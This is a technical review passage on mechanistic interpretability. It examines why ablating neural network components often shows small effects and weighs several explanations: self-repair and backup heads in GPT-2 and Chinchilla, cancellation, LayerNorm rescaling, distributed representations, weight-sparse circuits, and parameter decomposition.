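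### When the joint effect is smaller than the sum

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that removing components together had an effect well below the sum of their individual effects. The paper studies Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of about 100 million individual cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into more interpretable features, and deleted these features alone, in pairs and in threes. The effect of each deletion was measured as the change in features at layer 17, divided by how much those features vary.

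In an earlier study, pairs of features had a median ratio of 0.74. In the new experiments, seven triplets of features from related biological processes averaged 0.59, and one triplet that combined two different processes had a ratio of 0.56. Of 5,000 measurements on individual layer-17 features, 94.1% were below the sum and only seven were clearly above it.

By the definition of redundancy used here, these results are evidence against backups among the tested features. If one feature could fully replace another, the joint effect would be larger than the sum of the individual effects, as it is for the copies. A backup outside the triplet remains possible. Kendiukhov, however, calls the result redundancy and suggests that each feature carries a redundant copy of the information.

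A series path is a more natural explanation. Each triplet took one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so earlier features could feed later ones. If the three features form a chain and deleting any one blocks the whole signal, deleting two or three does no more damage than deleting one, and the ratios of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects would be 1/2 and 1/3. If each deletion instead halves the signal, deleting two features removes three-quarters of it and deleting three removes seven-eighths. The single effects sum to 1 and 1.5, so the ratios would be 0.75 and 0.58.

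| Arrangement | Two deleted | Three deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate additive contributions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Series, each deletion blocks the signal | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Series, each deletion halves the signal | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Geneformer | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The match with halving is very close. A series path also explains why the ratio falls from pairs to triplets, which Kendiukhov interprets as deepening redundancy. In such a path, the ratio falls with each added component even though nothing is redundant.

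The match doesn't prove that the features are in series, because features on separate paths would give the same ratios if their effects multiplied. The ratio could also fall because the score divides by the variation in layer-17 activations, which might grow as more features are deleted. To check for a series path, a researcher could delete the layer-0 feature and see whether the features at layers 5 and 11 become less active. Kendiukhov doesn't report this test for the triplets, but such links are plausible because, in a separate experiment, deleting a layer-5 feature substantially changed an average of about 109 features at layer 11.

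*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The researchers zeroed each of the 15 pairs of six important attention heads. For the pair with the strongest interaction, the single effects summed to 2.244, but the joint effect was only 0.732. A series path can't explain this, because both heads are in the same layer and neither receives the other's output. The two single effects average 1.122, so deleting at least one of the heads alone must have done more damage than deleting both.

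The paper also calls this redundancy, noting that the two heads are very similar. But a redundant head would limit the damage from losing the other, and here the remaining head seems to increase it, possibly because later layers process its output incorrectly when the other head is missing. The review *Genetic interaction networks* describes the genetic equivalent, a suppressive interaction, in which the double mutant is healthier than the sicker of the two single mutants.

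Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a similar reversal with one neuron and its connections. Their small network played the arcade game Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. Yet deleting that neuron with all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself, had almost no effect on the score. The same neuron was the most influential in the network when measured by the Shapley value, which averages a neuron's effect over many combinations of deletions.

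## Do other components compensate for the deleted one or cancel it?

Backups and cancellation can both make a deletion look harmless. Researchers compare two measures of the same deletion to find out whether either is occurring.

### Direct and total effects

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the model's output after every later component has reacted to the deletion. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every other component's output stayed the same. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that the direct effect is easy to calculate in a transformer because the logits depend almost linearly on the sum of the components' outputs. A researcher can therefore calculate how much any one component contributes to a logit.

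Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two measures:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the amount that later parts of the network made up.

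The gap alone doesn't reveal whether later components replaced the lost work or had been cancelling it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is the sum of one component and one later part. These are the two possibilities when the component contributes 3:

| Case | Component | Later part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, component deleted | 0 | 3 | 3 |
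| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, component deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the component's direct effect is 3 and the total effect of deleting it is 0. If the later part is a backup, the component was supplying the whole output but could be replaced. If the later part erases the component's contribution, the component had no net influence even in the intact network, so an ablation effect of zero is accurate. To tell the cases apart, we need to know what the later part was doing before the deletion.

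### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first known case of self-repair came from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Three of its attention heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, the researchers removed all three at once, and the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly influenced the output and called the eight strongest backup name movers.

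In the intact model, four of these eight heads resembled name movers, two copied both names, one copied the wrong name, and one followed the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the response on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the margin by about 0.85, three times the 0.28 drop from ordinary ablation.

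Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those three measurements can separate them. They therefore ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score from the intact model. When they removed other trios of heads instead, with similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method did less well elsewhere, and its rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12 across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism.

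Some of the self-repair in this circuit happens because GPT-2's negative heads, which lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote, do so less when the name movers are deleted. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these negative heads does on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Deleting the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so the margin partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues estimate that two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. They found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

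Other heads in GPT-2 also lower the margin for the correct name. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit did. Once the circuit is ablated, then, the other 118 heads together must lower the margin.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt they replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct effects of all the later layers before and after the replacement.

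In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs also responded. They normally lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response correlated most closely with the lost logit at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response there came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

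DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so networks can develop self-repair without it. Dropout might still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

If later layers restore 70% of a loss, or about two thirds as in the GPT-2 experiment, ablation understates a component's direct effect by a factor of about three. To shrink the effect to a thousandth of its size, later layers would have to restore 99.9% of the loss. The average repair in these experiments is far too small to make an important component look that unimportant, although repair on individual prompts can be more complete.

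### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and tested them on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. For Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, they used a million tokens from its training data. For many of the later heads, ablation lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. This difference, the amount of self-repair, varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so the model's prediction improved after the ablation.

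Some of this repair came from a change of scale. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Deleting a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the deletion, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

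Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Deleting the head changes the logit by 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change of scale offsets 38% of the head's contribution, even though no other component changes its output.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head reduced LayerNorm's divisor on all of these tokens, and replacing its output with its output on other text reduced the divisor on 91% of them. Across many layers and several models, LayerNorm offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication because the fractions vary widely. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the deletion and isn't evidence that another component acts as a backup.

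Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker opposition from late MLPs to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The responding neurons varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

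Some researchers speculate that backups exist because each layer improves the model's current guess, so a later head can do a task that an earlier head left undone. In support of this, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began moving names. But the heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have backups of this kind.

### Ablation as a dose

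*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair has a single explanation. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds in proportion to its input. The study therefore removes the signal gradually.

Its task is to judge whether a statement is true. Each statement has a partner with one detail changed, so that one of the pair is true and the other false. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two "core" neurons account for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, the researchers set it to

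(a + a′)/2 + λ · (a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value. At λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two and gives no information about which statement is true.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some λ, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a is 5 and a′ is 1. Setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to λ = −1.5, which goes further towards the wrong verdict than the partner's value does. If a′ is 4 instead, it corresponds to λ = −9. The same ablation can therefore be a mild disturbance for one pair of statements and an extreme one for another.

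The researchers then measured how much a later component r contributes to the verdict at each λ. They swapped r's activation for its value on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin of the correct verdict fell. The proposed law is a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is the contribution when the core neurons are neutral, and γ_r is the change in contribution for each unit of λ. A component with a negative γ_r contributes more as the core signal weakens and is called a "counterweight", while one with a positive γ_r is called a "relay".

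For example, if own_r is 1 and γ_r is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when the core is neutral and 3 when the core is reversed. A researcher who compared only the first two cases would see the contribution rise by 2 and might conclude that a backup had switched on. According to the law, the component was already opposing the core signal, and the ablation only removed that opposition.

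The study tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. For 68 of them, γ_r was reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

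Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They gradually moved a head's activation towards its value on a partner prompt and measured the interaction between that head and the rest of the model. For six IOI heads, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

Both results make a sudden switch unlikely for the components tested, but they don't show that all self-repair follows one rule. The count of 68 includes every direction with a reliable slope, whether or not a line fits it better than a curve would. According to the study, other smooth curves could also predict the held-out values. The study establishes the law only for λ between −1 and 1, because the response levels off beyond that range, and zero ablation can fall well outside it. It also covers only one true-or-false task at a single answer token, whereas Rushing and Nanda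 found the greatest variation on ordinary text. The uneven doses from ordinary ablations might explain some of that variation, but the study doesn't test this.

The two studies also differ on LayerNorm's role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the response to it, far below the earlier 30%. Both figures could be right, because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, but moving a neuron to its partner's value may not.

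A counterweight also doesn't have to oppose the right answer before the deletion, because it is defined only by the slope. As a group, GPT-2's eight backups already added 0.57 to the correct name's margin before anyone removed the name movers, and they added more afterward.

If other components compensate in proportion to the lost signal, they should also compensate for small deletions. Removing a weight that carries a thousandth of a head's signal would trigger about a thousandth of the compensation, which would hide the same fraction of the weight's effect as of the whole head's. A backup with a threshold might not respond to such a small loss. These experiments changed neurons, heads and layers, not single weights, so this remains a prediction.

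### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching copies a component's activation from one input into the model's run on another. Sometimes a component looks important under patching but dispensable under ablation, which can suggest that other components compensated for the ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the same mismatch can occur without compensation.

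The proof uses a simplified model in which the output is a sum of contributions and no component reacts to a change in another. Suppose a component contributes c_A to the output on input A and c_B on input B. While the model runs on B,

- patching in the component's activation from A changes the output by c_A − c_B
- deleting the component changes the output by −c_B

The effect of patching a component depends on how its activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deleting it depends on its activation level on the current input. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other.

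Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one component changes the model's answer but deleting any one does not. Suppose the model answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" when it is negative. The output is the sum of a constant 1 and four components, each of which contributes 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. The output is therefore 5 on A and −1 on B, so the model answers "yes" and "no" respectively. Patching any one component from A into B raises the output on B from −1 to 0.5, which changes the answer to "yes". Deleting any one component raises it only to −0.5, so the answer is still "no".

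Khemais attributes this result to redundancy, but no component here is a backup for another. Each further deletion raises the output by another 0.5, so deleting three components changes the answer. This is the additive case with a yes-or-no score. Measuring the output itself would show that one deletion removes half of the margin.

The same formulas allow larger mismatches:

| Contribution on A | Contribution on B | Change from patching A into B | Change from deleting on B |
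|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The component in the first row contributes nothing on B, so deleting it there has no effect, even though it is active on A. The component in the second row has the same output on both inputs, so patching it has no effect. The patch is a counterfactual ablation and the deletion is a zero ablation, so the theorem explains exactly why their results can differ.

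Khemais suggests that this construction reproduces the pattern seen in studies of self-repair, but the construction can't account for the Hydra effect. If no component reacts to another, a deletion's direct and total effects must be equal. McGrath and colleagues found that they differed, and also observed which later layers had changed.

Real transformers differ from the simplified model because deleting a head changes the input to the MLP that follows it. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablation experiments on small transformers. The simplified model predicted the network's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

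### Strong paths through a weak neuron

A single neuron can also have strong effects that cancel each other before they reach the output. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured this in a network that recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. One neuron in the first hidden layer is active on images of a 3 but adds almost nothing to the logit for 3.

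Its signal can reach that logit through any of the 128 neurons in the second hidden layer and any of the 128 in the third, which gives 16,384 paths. The neuron's net contribution might be small because every path is weak, or because strong paths cancel. To find out which, the researchers gradually changed the input from a blank image to the real one. At each step, they multiplied the slopes along a path, each of which measures how much one neuron changes when the previous one does. Adding up these small effects over all the steps gives the path's contribution, and the contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the neuron's.

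The positive and negative paths were strong and cancelled each other almost perfectly. Their totals were about as large as when the same neuron strongly raised the logit for 9 or lowered the logit for 8. This comparison matters because some cancellation among 16,384 paths is expected, since dividing any total into smaller parts can only increase the separate positive and negative sums. Some neurons in the second hidden layer also passed on almost none of the signal because their paths cancelled, while others did so because their paths were all weak.

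Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because its activity was a poor guide to its contribution, so the example can't show how common such cancellation is. They measured contributions in the intact network, without deleting the neuron. Deleting it could have a different effect, because removing a large input can switch later neurons on or off.

Cancellation can be useful to a network. In the retina, inhibition cancels excitation where an image is uniform, which leaves a signal at the edges. Deleting a cell that feeds both the excitatory and inhibitory pathways might therefore change little in uniform areas and a lot at edges. In a model of the mouse retina, Liu and colleagues found that some inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked. They suggest that this inhibition sharpens a cell's response.

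## Does a distributed representation explain small effects?

Compensation and cancellation hide larger effects, but a distributed representation could make the effects themselves small, because each component would contribute only a little. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic account. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things, whereas a local representation uses one unit for each thing.

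Each weight helps to store many of these patterns. To add a new pattern without wiping out the old ones, a learning rule can change a very large number of weights very slightly. Every change helps the new pattern, so the effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel out.

Suppose storing an item adjusts 10,000 weights, and each adjustment adds 0.0001 to the network's response to that item, for a total of 1. For an unrelated item, the same adjustments raise or lower the response at random, with a net effect of typically about 0.01. Now store 100 items in the same weights. Deleting one weight removes the 0.0001 it adds for a given item, along with the combined effect of its adjustments for the other 99. That combined effect is typically ten times larger and equally likely to raise or lower the response. For any one item, deleting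 a single weight would therefore strengthen the response about 46% of the time, making the weight look harmful, even though the 10,000 weights together store the item.

Hinton and colleagues tested a small network that linked 20 three-letter strings to 20 randomly chosen meanings through 20 middle units. Each word used many middle units. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, or 1.4%, and the errors typically affected several words. A local code could have given each word its own middle unit, but then losing a unit would have caused the network to fail on one word in 20, or 5%.

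But their main argument for distributed codes was efficiency, and deleting a unit from an efficient code doesn't necessarily have a smaller effect on average. For example, a group of units might represent the position of a dot on a plane. A local code divides the plane into small zones that don't overlap, with one unit for each. A coarse code uses large overlapping zones, and the combination of active units identifies the position. Deleting a unit from the local code leaves a small blind spot, while deleting one from the coarse code slightly blurs a large area. With 1,000 units, the average loss over the plane is about 0.1% in both cases. The average doesn't show which inputs are affected, and that is where the two codes differ.

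### Codes, computations and copies

Someone who attributes small effects to a "distributed representation" may mean that the code involves many units, that the computation involves many weights, or that the network has spare copies. Each of these can be true without the others.

Deleting a single neuron from a distributed code can even have a large effect. Eight on-off neurons can represent 256 items, each as a different combination of ons and offs. Every neuron helps represent every item, so the code is fully distributed. Deleting one neuron makes each item indistinguishable from exactly one other, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A local code, with one neuron for each of the 256 items, would lose at most one item, or 0.4%.

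Computing a feature can involve many weights even if the code is local. Suppose a neuron detects a feature by adding up 1,000 equally weighted inputs. Deleting one weight removes 0.1% of the neuron's input, but deleting the neuron removes the feature entirely.

Spare copies don't require a distributed code either. Two neurons that each respond only to the word "cat" can back each other up. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* describes how training might produce such copies. With dropout, a network that memorises its data could copy a piece of information to just enough extra units to survive the random deletions. Ari Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, some of them on random labels, which a network can only memorise. The networks trained on random labels lost little accuracy until the share of deleted units passed the dropout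 rate, then deteriorated much faster than networks trained on the true labels. Copies would produce this pattern, although the experiment didn't look for them.

Random deletions of increasing size can help to separate copies from a shared signal. Here is what we should expect for a feature with equal contributions from 1,000 neurons and for one with three full copies:

| Neurons deleted at random | Shared feature: signal lost | Three copies: chance of losing the feature |
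|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% |

As more components are ablated, the shared signal weakens steadily, while the copied feature stays at full strength until its last copy is removed. Detecting this difference requires a score that tracks the signal, such as the margin, rather than accuracy.

### The choice of parts

Whether a function looks distributed also depends on how we divide the network into parts. Suppose a network signals a feature by setting 1,000 neurons to 1, and later layers read it by averaging them. Deleting one neuron lowers the average by 0.1%. Deleting the direction in which all the neurons rise together removes the whole signal, because it lowers every activation from 1 to 0.

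The participation ratio turns this into an effective number of components:

(Σ_j |e_j|)² / Σ_j e_j²

where e_j is the effect of component j. With 1,000 neurons that each have an effect of 0.001, the ratio is 1,000. We could also describe the same layer by 1,000 perpendicular directions, one of which is the shared one. That direction has an effect of 1 and the others have none, so the ratio is 1. The network and its behaviour are the same in both descriptions.

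The direction's large effect doesn't by itself show that the direction is a real unit. If a score is a weighted sum of activations, removing the direction given by those weights always brings the score to zero, even if we made the score up. It would be better evidence if removing the direction ruined one behaviour and spared the rest. Removing a real unit would probably still have some side effects, because networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition). If a second feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the deleted one, the second feature loses 9% of its signal.

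Individual neurons aren't an arbitrary choice of parts, because the nonlinear activation function acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons in language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. A new description also doesn't always make a function look more concentrated. Rewriting the one-layer transformer in virtual weights still left tens of millions of helpful weights.

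### The dispute over single units

In 2018, researchers disagreed about whether it was worth studying individual units in image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for its favourite class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for that class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. If selective units did most of the work, deleting them should have done the most damage. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The researchers warned that interpreting a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

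Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the deletions but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes is 73 points in total, so on these rounded figures those two classes account for about half of it. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when deleted.

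When the worst-hit of 365 classes is picked out, some large drops will appear by chance, particularly with only 200 test images per class. The researchers therefore ran the same test on random directions. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotated back. Deleting individual units damaged the worst-hit class more than deleting random directions did. If the layer's representation were not aligned with individual units, both kinds of deletion should have done about the same damage.

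Both groups' measurements can be right. Zhou and colleagues also found that selective units mattered less for overall accuracy, but these units mattered more for the class they affected most. Many of the small overall effects therefore came from specialised units whose effects on one class were diluted by averaging over all classes. The code was still partly distributed, because most classes relied on several units and a unit could matter for several classes. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

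Training could make the representation more distributed. When the researchers applied 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer, the largest class-specific drop from ablating a unit shrank for every unit in that layer, but the network's accuracy fell by 2%.

### The same algorithm in fewer or more neurons

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) produced concentrated and distributed versions of the same solution. Their networks learned to add two numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. Such networks often fit their training examples long before they can handle new ones, a delay called grokking. The networks that generalised all represented each number as an angle and added the angles.

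Under standard training, some neurons receive a learning signal too weak to overcome weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero. These neurons end up with almost no influence on the next layer. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer went nearly unused for this reason. The researchers then changed the training rule so that every neuron received a signal of equal size. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254 when measured by the size of their outgoing weights, and from about 108 to 205 when measured by how much deleting each neuron changed the right answer's logit. Accuracy on new examples was similar, at 99.8% for the concentrated network that standard training produced and 97.6% for the distributed one.

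They then deleted neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining:

| Order of deletion | Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average accuracy as the deleted share goes from 0 to 80% | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | The same | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging neuron first | Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 0.5 | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Share removed before accuracy falls below 0.9 | 62% | 20% |

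A randomly chosen neuron could easily have a small effect in either network, but for different reasons. In the concentrated network it may be idle, while in the distributed network it probably contributes a small part of the computation. Deleting the neurons with the smallest weights first distinguishes these cases, because the concentrated network can lose three times as many as the distributed one. The distributed network can lose more when the neurons with the largest weights are deleted first.

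The distributed network also had spare capacity. By removing the least harmful neuron at each step, the researchers could remove 160 of its 256 neurons before accuracy fell below 0.9, compared with 191 in the concentrated network. So a neuron can contribute to the network's computation and still be dispensable.

Nearly unused neurons helped the concentrated network learn a new task. It learned subtraction in 640 rounds of training, while the distributed network needed 1,540. In a separate set of runs, removing these neurons before the concentrated network learned subtraction did not change its accuracy on addition, but it raised the training needed for subtraction from 652 rounds to 1,204.

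These are very small networks with a known algorithm, and a language model may contain both kinds of solution at once. But the comparison shows that the task alone doesn't determine how many neurons take part in the computation.

### Training with few weights

Another way to test whether a behaviour needs many weights is to train a network with few nonzero ones. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. On simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss.

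One circuit uses 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine weights to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any opening quote, and another activates positively for double quotes and negatively for single quotes. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

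This behaviour doesn't require thousands of weights. A dense model might still use thousands, since nothing in its training discourages it. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. On harder tasks, some concepts still involved several nodes that also served other functions.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested whether a single weight has a describable role. The study deleted one weight at a time and found the tokens whose predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test the rule on new text, the study restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. Rules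 passed reliably for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

Deleting one weight changed the loss by between less than 0.000001 and more than 0.001 nats. The sparse models had many weights with effects above 0.0001 nats, and the dense models had almost none. This fits the idea that dense models divide their work among more weights, but it is weak evidence about how they divide it. If only 1% of a model's weights are nonzero, each nonzero weight's equal share of the work is 100 times larger than in a dense model of the same size. Larger effects are also easier to describe. For the dense model Pythia-70m, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of test text. Some dense weights may have roles that the method couldn't detect.

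The small circuits have also drawn criticism. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a clause about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The circuit search still found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Deleting the right nodes can therefore create behaviour that the full model never had.

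Some circuits also failed where the full model succeeded. On sentences with two names, the task was to choose the pronoun that matched the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits gave the right answer almost no probability. A circuit that chose the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name would fail this way.

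Drori's LayerNorm result shows that a search can find a small circuit even when the function is distributed across many nodes. Suppose 100 nodes each contribute a little to the right answer, and the search keeps only five. If the whole stream also shrinks to a twentieth of its size, LayerNorm scales the remaining signal back up to full strength, so five nodes appear to do the job that 100 had shared. When Drori fixed LayerNorm's scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Drori attributes these failures to the search method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is promising.

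### Looking for better parts

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of a trained network, without changing it, that match its functions more closely than single weights do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) uses a version that splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output.

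A subcomponent with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries. If its input and output patterns are both perfectly even, deleting one entry removes a millionth of its output signal, while deleting the whole subcomponent removes all of it. Deleting weights one at a time would therefore barely reveal such a mechanism.

The method trains the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one token. Ablating any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. This condition guards against cancellation, because two subcomponents both count as needed if ablating them together leaves the output unchanged but ablating either one alone changes it.

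The researchers decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. For example, several heads in the model's second attention layer attend to the previous token, so deleting one head would leave the others still doing so. But a single subcomponent contributes to this behaviour in all of them. Deleting it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting any other subcomponent of the same type changed little. The function is therefore spread across several heads but concentrated in one subcomponent. The heads also read mostly different information from the residual stream, which suggests that they aren't spare copies of one another.

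The decomposition is only approximate. With only the needed subcomponents active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. Braun and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to ablate the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and about 25 after 160. Some of those subcomponents must therefore matter in combination, although the researchers argue that a correct decomposition wouldn't have to withstand every such attack.

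### Predictions beyond small effects

If a distributed code is the reason for small effects, damage should also make the network confuse items with similar codes. In the word network that Hinton and colleagues tested, 83 of the 140 errors after losing a unit were the exact meaning of a different word. They compare this with deep dyslexia, in which brain damage can lead a person shown the word "peach" to say "apricot". These substitutions also depended on connections among the meaning units, which pulled a damaged pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning. Without such connections, a distributed code might produce meaningless blends instead.

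A distributed representation should also recover from damage in a characteristic way. Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the middle units, which lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then relearned the words much faster than it had improved from the same accuracy during its original training. When they left a few words out of the retraining, the network improved on those as well, even though the meanings were random, so the other words carried no information about them. Since every weight helped to store every word, correcting the weights for some words also moved them back towards values that suited the rest.

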